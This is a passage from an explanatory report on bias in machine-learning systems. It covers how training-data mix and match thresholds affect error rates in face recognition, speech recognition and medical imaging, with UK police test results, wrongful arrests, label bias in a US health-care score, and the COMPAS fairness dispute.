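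The sex gap may also depend on the size of the data set, as expected from the learning curves. Raumanns and colleagues trained each model on about 3,500 images. They contrast their result with an earlier test of a commercial skin-cancer system, which found no significant difference between the sexes. That system was trained on more than 150,000 images, most of them from men.

Training on equal numbers of men and women can also leave a model performing worse for men, the reverse of the usual gap. In *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection*, a model trained on a sex-balanced set of brain scans was markedly better at detecting the disease in women.

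### Faces: equal numbers, unequal accuracy

Face detection means finding the faces in a picture, without identifying anyone. Moussi and colleagues used their labelled photographs to train detectors with one group left out, keeping the number of images constant. The detector trained without Black faces found 83.5% of the Black faces in the test, while those trained without Asian or Indian faces found 85.7% and 86.5% of the Black faces, respectively. Leaving out Black faces therefore lowered their detection rate by only two or three percentage points. The detector trained without Asian faces still found 92% of Asian faces, a higher share than any of these detectors found of Black faces. The researchers had matched the test images for difficulty, so blur or partly hidden faces should not explain the difference between Asian and Black faces.

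Leaving out one sex had a similarly small effect. Leaving out women reduced the share of women's faces found from 76.0% to 74.5%, and leaving out men reduced the share of men's from 73.0% to 71.1%.

Telling people apart is a harder task, and there the training mix matters much more. In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020), Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer trained the same network 42 times, using two training collections, three loss functions and seven mixes of men and women. They set the threshold so that the system would wrongly match only one in 100,000 pairs of different people, then counted how many pairs of photographs of the same person it matched correctly. These are the results for white people in one test collection, using a standard loss function and training sets of equal size:

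| Women's share of the training data | Men matched correctly | Women matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 55.2% |
| 25% | 89.6% | 68.7% |
| 50% | 86.6% | 81.7% |
| 75% | 85.0% | 80.2% |
| 100% | 56.5% | 80.1% |

Women gained about 26 points as their share of the training data rose from zero to half, then gained no more. Men remained ahead even when women made up three-quarters of the data. Missing data accounts for most of the gap in the top row, but not for the 5 points that remain when women and men are equally represented. *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020) reached a similar conclusion after balancing a popular training collection in which about 27% of the people were women. After balancing, the system was still worse at distinguishing pairs of images of the same woman from pairs of two different women than it was at the same task for men.

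The choice of loss function could matter more than the data. On photographs of African Americans, a model trained on the larger of the two collections with the standard loss correctly matched 94.8% of men's pairs and 83.2% of women's. Removing men from the training data until the sexes were equal raised these figures to 97.6% and 84.3%, which slightly widened the gap. Training on the unbalanced data with a newer loss function raised them to 99.9% and 99.7%. This reduced the gap to about 0.2 percentage points, but the model still missed women's pairs about four times as often as men's (0.30% versus 0.07%).

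Experiments on race also give reason to doubt that equal numbers are best. Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, compared 89 racial mixes of training data, each with 5,000 people and 18 photographs per person. The training and test data used four groups: African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. A mix with 30% African faces and 23.3% from each other group gave more even accuracy across groups than 25% of each, and overall accuracy was 75% for both. The most even accuracy came from a mix of 25% African and 75% Asian faces.

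The experiment doesn't show that others should use that last mix. The best of 89 mixes may have come out on top partly by luck, and results can also be even because they are equally poor. The faces in the Asian and Indian training photographs were also larger than those in the test photographs, so the groups differed in more than race. Still, the experiment is a fair reason to doubt that equal numbers from each group produce equal accuracy.

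### When the mix matters

Leaving a group out of the training data sometimes does great harm and sometimes none. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) looked for a general explanation using chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. They took partly trained models and trained them further on 11 mixes of data, raising a group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether all or none of the additional data came from them. A skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the additional data contained none of them.

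The best predictor of which groups would benefit from a larger share of the data was whether the model already represented the groups differently. The usual explanations, that a group was scarce in the original training data or that the model had been doing badly on it, did not consistently predict a benefit. Before giving its answer, a neural network turns each image or text into a long list of numbers. If patients with the same diagnosis get similar lists whichever group they belong to, what the model learns from one group carries over to the other, but if the lists differ by group, the model needs examples from both.

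Alloula and colleagues trained a model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, with some of the digits red and others green. Colour is irrelevant to the task, and leaving out one colour during the additional training did almost no harm. Leaving out the digits above five did a lot of harm, because learning that 3 is odd does not help the model recognise a 7.

They also proved a limit on the harm for models whose internal representation stays fixed. If two such models differ only in the mix used for the additional training, a group's accuracy can differ between them by at most 2ε plus the difference in overall accuracy. Here ε is the total variation distance between the groups' representations among people with the same true outcome, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy differs by 1 percentage point, the limit is 5 percentage points.

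In two large medical models, balancing the additional data by sex or race did little, while balancing by the type or angle of X-ray improved accuracy by two or three points. This does not show that race and sex rarely matter, because the models had usually already learned from all the groups, and the effects were up to ten times as strong when the researchers retrained whole networks. Coarse categories such as "white" and "non-white" may also hide a subgroup whose accuracy does depend on its share of the data. Alloula and colleagues warn that people could use the finding as an excuse not to collect data on marginalised groups.

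### Speech recognition

Speech recognition is the best-known deployed product in which a shortage of data is a plausible cause of a racial gap. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate (wrong, missing and added words divided by words spoken) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five systems did worse for Black speakers.

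The researchers also compared identical short phrases spoken by Black and white speakers. The gap was just as large, so differences in grammar or vocabulary could not explain it. They concluded that the systems had trouble with the sound of Black speakers' English, probably because the training recordings contained too little of it.

That explanation fits the learning curves, but it is an inference. The companies had not published their training recordings, and outsiders could not retrain the systems with more Black speakers to see whether the gap narrowed, as Larrazabal and colleagues did with X-rays. The interviews with Black and white speakers also came from different collections, recorded in different parts of the country, so accents and recording conditions may have contributed to the gap. The error rates describe products from before 2020.

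## How match thresholds produce false suspicion in face recognition

In the experiments above, the mix of training faces mattered most when the task was to tell people apart. Police use software that does this to look for suspects, and its mistakes can bring innocent people under suspicion. How often that happens in each group depends on the match threshold as well as the model. Changing the threshold can make a large gap between groups disappear or return, even when the model and its training data stay the same.

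### How a face search works

A face recognition model computes a list of numbers for each photograph. Developers train it so that the lists are similar for two photographs of the same person and dissimilar for photographs of different people. To compare two photographs, the software computes a similarity score from their lists, often on a scale from 0 to 1, and treats them as a match if the score is above a threshold.

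One-to-one matching compares two photographs, as when a passport gate checks a traveller's face against the passport picture. A false match there lets in an impostor. One-to-many matching, or identification, compares a photograph (the "probe") with every picture in a database and returns the most similar ones as candidates. If the person in the probe is not in the database, every candidate is wrong.

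Testers search for people who are not in the database, and the share of these searches that still return a candidate is the false positive identification rate. They also search for people who are in the database, and the share of these searches that return the right person is the true positive identification rate.

False positives become more likely as the database grows, because each added photograph could be of a lookalike. If a single comparison has probability f of a false match and the database holds N photographs, the false positive identification rate is 1 − (1 − f)^N, assuming the comparisons are independent. When the result is small, it is close to N × f. If f is 1 in 100 million, about one in 56,000 searches returns a wrong candidate when the database holds 1,800 photographs, compared with about one in six when it holds 19 million.

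British police use one-to-many matching in three ways. In a retrospective search, staff search a database for the person in an existing image, such as a still from a shop's security camera. Live systems compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and thirteen forces had used them by November 2025, according to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*. In officer-initiated recognition, an officer photographs someone with a phone and searches for them on the spot. A false match in a live or phone search affects the person in front of the camera, while a false match in a retrospective search affects someone in the database who may have been nowhere near the crime.

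### Gender Shades and the NIST tests

In *Gender Shades* (2018), the best-known study of racial bias in face software, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify a face as male or female. The study did not test identification, because these products classify a face without matching it to anyone in a database.

Buolamwini and Gebru first examined two standard benchmarks and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. They then built their own benchmark from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The standard benchmarks were used for testing, so their make-up better explains how companies could have overlooked the errors than what caused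 them. The companies had not published their training data.

In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face recognition algorithms on about 18 million photographs. In one-to-one matching, false positive rates commonly differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. They were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women generally had more false positives than men. Differences in false negatives were much smaller. In one-to-many searches of American police photographs, Black women had the highest false positive rates, but NIST found no detectable gap in some of the most accurate algorithms.

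Newer tests still show large ratios. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, cites a Federation of American Scientists figure for the top-performing system of March 2025. The system's false positive rate for West African women over 65 was 358 times its rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. These two groups are the extremes among many, and the ratio does not show how common the errors are. Rates of 358 and 1 in a million have the same ratio as rates of 35.8% and 0.1%, but the second pair would produce vastly more false matches.

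### Testing the Police National Database search

British police forces can search more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database using Cognitec's face recognition software. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested the software for the Home Office, which published the results in December 2025.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test on 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets. They posed for custody-style photographs, smartphone and camera pictures, and selfies. The researchers searched for them in a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white women and men. They ran 3,513 searches with the person's own photograph in the database and 3,914 without it.

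With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. A supplier could fairly advertise 99.9% accuracy, with almost no difference between groups. But without a threshold, a search for somebody who is not in the database also returns a list of candidates, all of them wrong. The table shows the results per 1,000 searches at five thresholds. The second column covers searches for people in the database, and the others cover searches for people who are not in it.

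| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong candidate: white | Wrong candidate: Asian | Wrong candidate: Black | Wrong candidate: Black men | Wrong candidate: Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 919 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 0.4 | 40 | 55 | 4 | 99 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 24 | 186 | 237 | 62 | 385 |
| 0.70 | 998 | 116 | 437 | 510 | 268 | 716 |

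At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive identification rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. The rate also differed by age, at 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41. The laboratory recorded only ethnicity, sex and age, so the test did not measure error rates for disabled people.

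The apparent size of the racial gap depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate of wrong results for Black people was about 140 times the rate for white people, and the difference was about 55 wrong results per 1,000 searches. At 0.70, the ratio fell to 4.4, but the difference grew to 394 per 1,000. A lower threshold can therefore reduce the ratio while adding many more false suspicions for the group that already had the most.

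The exact ratios are also uncertain. The standard error for Black women at 0.80 was 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 15%. For white people, the standard error was as large as the rate, as would happen if a single person accounted for every false positive. One more or one fewer such person would change the ratio greatly. There is little doubt, however, that a gap exists at this threshold.

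Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false positive, but it made the software miss more people, at rates that differed by race. It found 97.9% of the Asian people in the database, 91.3% of the white people and 86.9% of the Black people. In police work, a miss mostly harms the victim of the crime, while a false positive harms someone who may have had nothing to do with it.

The reliability of a result also depends on how many of the people searched for are in the database. Suppose police use a threshold of 0.80 to search for 1,000 Black women, 100 of whom are in the database. The software would find about 99 of the 100 and return wrong candidates for about 89 of the other 900. Nearly half of the searches that produced a result would point only to the wrong people. For 1,000 white women, the software would again find about 99 of the 100, but it would return wrong candidates for about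 one of the other 900.

These rates come from a test database with groups of equal size. The Police National Database is about 100 times larger and almost certainly much less balanced. Most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe photograph, so the error rate for each group depends partly on how many photographs of that group the database holds. In the arrest figures that the National Physical Laboratory used, 69% of those arrested were white men and 1% were Black women. If the Police National Database has the same make-up, it holds over 400 times as many white men as the test database but only about six times as many Black women. In that case, the real error rates are probably higher than the test's at the same threshold, and the ratio between groups is probably smaller.

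### The dispute over the threshold

The Home Office and police chiefs knew about the bias for over a year before the public did. Drawing on internal documents, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order the next month after forces complained that they were getting too few leads. Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, according to a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*.

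The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

The forces had some reason to complain. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the rate of correct matches by only about seven percentage points, but those photographs were mostly sharp and well posed. Blurred stills from security cameras tend to get lower scores even for the right person, so a stricter threshold may discard many correct matches in practice. But a count of searches with possible matches also includes wrong matches. To judge the trade-off, police would need to know how many of the 420 lost results had included the right person, and how the wrong ones were distributed between groups.

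Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The Home Office replied that trained officers review every result before anyone acts on it, and that it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias. It planned to test the algorithm in early 2026. Neither the Home Office nor the police chiefs would disclose the threshold in use.

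The official bodies that might have objected had not known about the bias. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the previous week, despite regular contact with the Home Office. The APCC (2025), which represents elected police and crime commissioners, attributed the absence of known harm more to luck than to design.

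### What "no significant bias" means

The National Physical Laboratory has tested other police software on the same 401 people, so differences between the results cannot come from who took part. Its first test, for the Metropolitan Police, covered NEC's NeoFace. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false positives between ethnic groups at a threshold of 0.6, but at lower thresholds Black people had more false positives (National Physical Laboratory, 2023). Companies define their own scales, so 0.6 on NeoFace does not correspond to 0.6 on Cognitec's software.

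The results were similar for Apollo 4, a live system made by Corsight. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), participants walked past police cameras in central London. At a threshold of 55, which some forces have used, the system recognised 89% of participants on the watchlist. With a watchlist of 18,000 people, it would give a false alert for about one in 5,700 passers-by who were not on the list.

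At that setting, the National Physical Laboratory considered the system equitable, meaning that any differences between groups were either statistically insignificant or of no consequence to the people affected. At 50, the differences in false alerts were significant, so the laboratory did not consider the system equitable. The false alert rate for the worst-affected group also exceeded 1 in 1,000, the limit suggested in national police guidance for most deployments. A buyer who knows only that the software "passed" would not know that a small change in one setting could make it fail.

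"Not statistically significant" can also mean that the test was too small to detect a difference. At a threshold of 55, only three participants (an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man) caused a false alert, even with a test watchlist of 180,000. Three cases are too few to show whether false alerts are more common in one group. Even if none of the 60 Black women in the test had caused a false alert, the true rate among Black women could still have been almost 5%.

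The Home Office's assurance about its new algorithm has the same limitation. The description fits an algorithm by the French company Idemia that the National Physical Laboratory evaluated in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). A test with so few people can rule out a gap as large as the one in Cognitec's software at a threshold of 0.80, but not a much smaller one, which could still affect many people across hundreds of thousands of searches a year.

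Street conditions can affect recognition rates as much as demographic group. Apollo 4 recognised 93% of participants on the watchlist in videos from one day at Piccadilly Circus, but 84% in videos from another day on Oxford Street. Rates varied slightly less across groups defined by ethnicity and sex, from 86% for white men to 94% for Black men, and this variation could have been due to chance.

Police forces' own figures from live deployments are harder to interpret. The Metropolitan Police reported one false alert among almost half a million faces in a pilot in Croydon, south London. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the force had not released the full evaluation. That rate would be far lower than one in 5,700, though the software, threshold and watchlist may have differed. A single false alert is also too few to show whether error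 rates differ between groups.

### When officers trust the match

A wrong candidate does no harm if an officer recognises the mistake. The government asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, to find out whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectorate reported in November 2026.

Police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's account of the inspection. In each of those roughly 216,000 searches, somebody had to decide whether a candidate was the right person. Inspectors found that officers sometimes relied too heavily on a possible match without enough other checks. Forces did not always record their searches, and they had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

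The missing records make it hard to establish how much harm the bias has caused. If nobody wrote down why a person became a suspect, neither that person nor an inspector can trace the suspicion to a face search. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from Police National Database searches by November 2025, according to the documents Wilding and Boffey obtained. But nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a wrong match. Keeping old photographs also exposes people to searches that should no longer include them.

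A wrong face recognition match led Detroit police to arrest Robert Williams, a Black man, in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. The search had matched a grainy still from the shop's camera to an old driving-licence photograph of him. Officers put that photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft in person. She picked Williams, who spent about 30 hours in custody.

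The same force arrested Porcha Woodruff, a Black woman, for a carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. The woman in the video was not visibly pregnant. The victim had picked Woodruff out of a line-up that used her 2015 mugshot, although police had access to a more recent picture. In New Jersey, Nijeer Parks, a Black man, spent ten days in jail in 2019 over a theft about 30 miles from where he had been.

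In both Detroit cases, the line-up depended on the face recognition match, so it was not independent evidence. The software searches a large database for whoever looks most like the person in the video. A wrong match is probably a good lookalike, and a witness who sees that face next to five random ones is likely to choose it. An alibi, phone records or a fingerprint would be independent evidence, because an innocent lookalike is no more likely than anyone else to have been at the scene.

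By January 2025, The Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false face recognition matches. The count includes only cases that came to light, often because someone had the means to sue, so it can't be used to calculate how often such arrests happen or how much more often they happen to Black people. It also doesn't separate the algorithm's errors from the investigators'. Ordinary checks could have prevented the arrests described here, even with the same software.

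Live face recognition can involve fewer successive mistakes. Cameras in London misidentified Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, and he says police detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. He was not arrested and has taken the Metropolitan Police to court.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, considers police face recognition too dangerous even if it is fully accurate (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*). Its objection concerns surveillance, so equal error rates would not resolve it.

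In Britain, the legal debate has focused on safeguards. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes the laws governing police use of face recognition as a patchwork, and the government consulted on replacing them until February 2026. On 4 November 2026 the government announced new legislation and an independent watchdog for current and future technologies of this kind (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). The watchdog would need to know the threshold in use and when someone changes it, because approving an algorithm once would not have prevented the 2024 reversal on the Police National Database.

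### Whom officers choose to search for

An algorithm that worked equally well on every group would still produce unequal results if police used it more on some groups. Officers in South Wales made 271 phone scans in 2025, including 14 of children. Ethnic minority people made up 24% of those scanned but about 7% of the population, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026), which summarises figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained and The Guardian reported.

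Police do not meet a random sample of residents, so the population may be the wrong comparison. But ethnic minority people made up only 11% of those arrested in the area. At that rate, they would have accounted for about 30 of the 271 scans, but they accounted for about 65. This disparity arose before the software compared any faces. Patrol areas and the kinds of incidents may have contributed to it, so it does not prove that officers chose people because of their race. The force has said it is reviewing its approach.

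When police scan faces on the street, any difference in how often they scan each group multiplies the difference in false match rates. If officers scan members of one group four times as often per head, and each scan is ten times as likely to produce a false match, false matches per head are 40 times as common. Correcting the algorithm alone would still leave them four times as common. Phone scans are also spreading. Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* found that Merseyside Police had put face recognition software on 125 officers' phones in one pilot area.

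The National Physical Laboratory estimated how the choice of probe images in retrospective searches would change who comes under suspicion. It looked at the top candidate returned at a threshold of 0.70 when the person searched for was not in the database. With equal numbers of probes from each group, 37% of these wrong candidates were Black women and 4% were white men. When the researchers weighted the probes to match arrest numbers, 9% were Black women and 29% were white men. They concluded that the mix of people searched for can have a larger effect on who comes under suspicion than algorithmic bias.

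The algorithm's bias remained after the reweighting. White men would be 69% of the people searched for but 29% of the wrong top candidates. Black women would be 1% and 9%, and Asian men 7% and 27%. So even if every search were justified, the searches would disproportionately bring innocent Black women and Asian men under suspicion.

### Is training data to blame?

In 2019, NIST found that many algorithms from China did not have the high false positive rates for East Asian faces that other algorithms did. This is the best evidence from deployed products that training data contribute to the gap, because Chinese developers probably train on more East Asian faces. But NIST had no access to the training data and treated the connection as a subject for further research. Developers in different countries may also differ in their methods and in how they tune their products.

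The Police National Database test gives much weaker evidence about the cause, because the National Physical Laboratory tested finished software without examining Cognitec's training data. At the same threshold, Black women had about 25 times as many false positives as Black men, which an overall shortage of Black faces in the training data would not explain. A shortage of Black women in particular could explain it, but so could a difference in how the model handles some feature of the photographs.

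Asian people had the highest rate of correct matches at 0.90 and many false positives at 0.80, which suggests that the software gives high scores to pairs of Asian faces whether or not they show the same person. Black men had the lowest rate of correct matches and few false positives, as if their scores were lower overall. A single threshold would then be stricter in effect for one group than for another. Unrepresentative training data could have caused these shifts, but the choice of loss function could also have contributed, since it made a large difference in the experiments on sex described earlier.

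To test whether a lack of training photographs of Black women caused the gap, Cognitec could retrain the same model with more of them and measure the error rates again, choosing thresholds that give the same overall rate of correct matches. Replacing Cognitec's software with another company's product would not test this, because if the gap narrowed, the cause could be the new training data, the new model or the new threshold.

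## Health and criminal-risk scores trained on a stand-in outcome

Nobody outside Cognitec could retrain its software to find out why it produced so many false matches for Black women. Researchers who studied a widely used American health-care score had much better access, because they knew which records it used and which label it predicted, and could compare its scores with patients' medical histories. They traced a large racial disparity to the label and found no sign that a shortage of data on Black patients caused it.

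Label bias is measurement bias in the label. It often arises because the outcome that matters, such as illness or crime, is hard to observe, so developers use a proxy, such as medical spending or arrests. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) treats label bias and underrepresentation as separate defects, and a data set can have either one without the other.

### A health score that predicted spending

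Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals use scores to choose patients. By industry estimates, these scores cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used scores, using records from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital.

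The score is based on a year of insurance claims, including the patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The model was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

Spending can serve as a proxy for need because sick people generally cost more, but at the hospital it understated Black patients' need relative to white patients'. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Black patients cost more on average overall ($8,442 a year against $7,540), but they were also considerably sicker, with 1.9 active chronic illnesses against 1.2.

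All the patients had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the lower spending. But poverty can make it hard to travel to a clinic or take time off work, Black patients may trust doctors less, and doctors may treat them differently. The researchers cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

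The score was close to calibrated across races for spending, but far from it for illness. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Illness counts depend on who gets a diagnosis, but laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern. At a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

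Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer cut-off to estimate the effect on admissions. They repeatedly replaced the white patient just above the 97th percentile with the Black patient just below it, as long as the Black patient was sicker. These swaps raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

More records of Black patients would not have fixed this, because the score's predictions of their costs were already about right on average, and extra data could only have improved those predictions.

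### Changing only the label

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same patients, inputs and training method but a different label for each. "Avoidable cost" means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
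|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each model was best at finding what its label measured, but not by a wide margin. The racial make-up of the top group varied much more, with the share of Black patients almost doubling between the first label and the last. A developer who compared only the models' predictive performance might think the choice of label was minor.

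The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients. The researchers suggested keeping the sample, inputs and training process but changing the label to an index that combined health and cost. With that change, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Because only the label had changed, this is more convincing evidence of a cause than most studies of deployed systems provide. When the study appeared, the researchers and the manufacturer were still working on a better version for a future release.

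Doctors did little to correct the bias, even though they could see patients' records. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those among them with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

If no better label is available, removing some inputs can help. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, trained two models to predict cost on a synthetic version of the hospital's data, one with all the available inputs and one without past spending and demographic details. Whatever the number of places in the programme, the model with fewer inputs identified more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients. Past spending helps to predict future spending partly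 because both reflect access to care, which has little to do with need.

### Health scores since the study

*Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) reports that such programmes in Medicaid, the American public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, are still usually based on cost and hospital use. Hospital use may be the less skewed label, because in the experiment above, the label based on emergency visits and hospital stays selected more Black patients than total cost did.

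Sheth and colleagues tested ranking patients by how much the programme is likely to help them. Some clinics in Washington State switched to this method in September 2024, while others kept ranking patients by their risk of needing hospital care. Among 9,266 high-risk patients, the switch reduced emergency visits and hospital stays by 92 per 1,000 patient-months, about half the expected number. The estimated reduction was 65 for Black patients and 106 for white patients, but the estimates were too imprecise to show a real difference.

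Halving hospital use is a surprisingly large effect to get from changing the order in which staff contact patients. The clinics were not randomly assigned, and all but one of the authors work for Waymark, the company that ran the programme. The result needs to be replicated elsewhere before anyone relies on it.

Training on diagnoses instead of cost does not necessarily remove label bias, because many people have an illness that no doctor has recorded. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, measured this in UK Biobank, a research project that tested every participant's blood on joining, whether or not a doctor saw a reason to. Of the participants whose blood results were in the diabetic range, 19% had no record of the disease. For anaemia, the figure was 62%.

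The researchers trained some models on recorded diagnoses and others on blood test results, then used each to choose which 10% of people without a diagnosis to test. Among non-white participants whose results were in the disease range for diabetes, the model trained on diagnoses selected 32% and the model trained on blood results selected 89%. White participants showed no such difference. The improvement came from testing many more non-white participants. The second model selected 74% of them, and only about 3% of those it selected had a result in the disease range. Part of the difference may also come from the blood test, which can read higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar.

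Among participants with a low blood count, anaemia records were more complete for non-white participants (57%) than for white ones (36%). Label bias therefore does not always disadvantage the same group, even within one health system.

Testing a model against recorded diagnoses can hide how poorly it detects the disease itself. Of the anaemia models that Jeong and colleagues compared, the one that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at identifying people whose blood already showed anaemia, because it had learned whom doctors would diagnose.

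Some researchers are trying to detect bad labels before a model goes into use. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) proposes a measure based on how easily a model learns from each group's data. The measure differed clearly between high-risk Black and white patients when the label was total cost, but the difference disappeared when the label was chronic illnesses.

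*Redesigning Medicaid frailty algorithms* (2026) found that the systems states use to identify medically frail adults miss most adults with functional disabilities, and that this disproportionately affects American Indian, Alaska Native, Black and rural members. Its suggested remedies include counting more diagnoses and no longer requiring a doctor's certificate.

American law now covers software that supports decisions about patient care. A 2024 rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, forbids the health-care organisations it covers to discriminate through such tools. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age or disability. A federal court has since struck down the gender-identity provisions of the wider regulation, but its core protections remain in force, according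 to the US health department (HHS, 2026). A search for such inputs could easily miss a case like the care-management score, which did not use race as an input but disadvantaged Black patients through the outcome it was trained to predict.

### Re-arrest and the COMPAS score

American courts use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial and sometimes what sentence to impose. The scores are supposed to predict whether a person will commit another crime, but nobody has a complete record of crimes, so developers use re-arrest as the label.

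The best-known example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by a company called Northpointe. It draws on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records, and rates people from 1 to 10. In 2016 the investigative news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and looked up whether each had a new arrest within two years. These are the results from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, counting any score of 5 or more as a prediction of re-arrest:

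| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased. Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score among people who were not arrested again, while white defendants were much more likely to have a low score among those who were.

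Northpointe replied that the score was equally predictive for both groups. The last row of the table supports this, since flagged defendants were about equally likely to be re-arrested whatever their race. ProPublica answered that this was the viewpoint of the judges who use the score, and that things look very different to a defendant it wrongly labels a future criminal.

ProPublica also mistakenly kept some re-arrested people in its data, which inflated the overall re-arrest rate. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts the correct rate at 36.2%, not 45.1%. The correction also changes the share of flagged people who were re-arrested, but it has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity ProPublica reported remains.

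### Why both sides could be right

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are true positives. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Alexandra Chouldechova shows how PPV is related to the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR) and the base rate, *p*.

Take a group of N people. The score correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) of them and wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × FPR. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongly flagged people for every correctly flagged one. Therefore

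N × (1 − p) × FPR = (1 − PPV)/PPV × N × p × (1 − FNR)

and dividing both sides by N × (1 − p) gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

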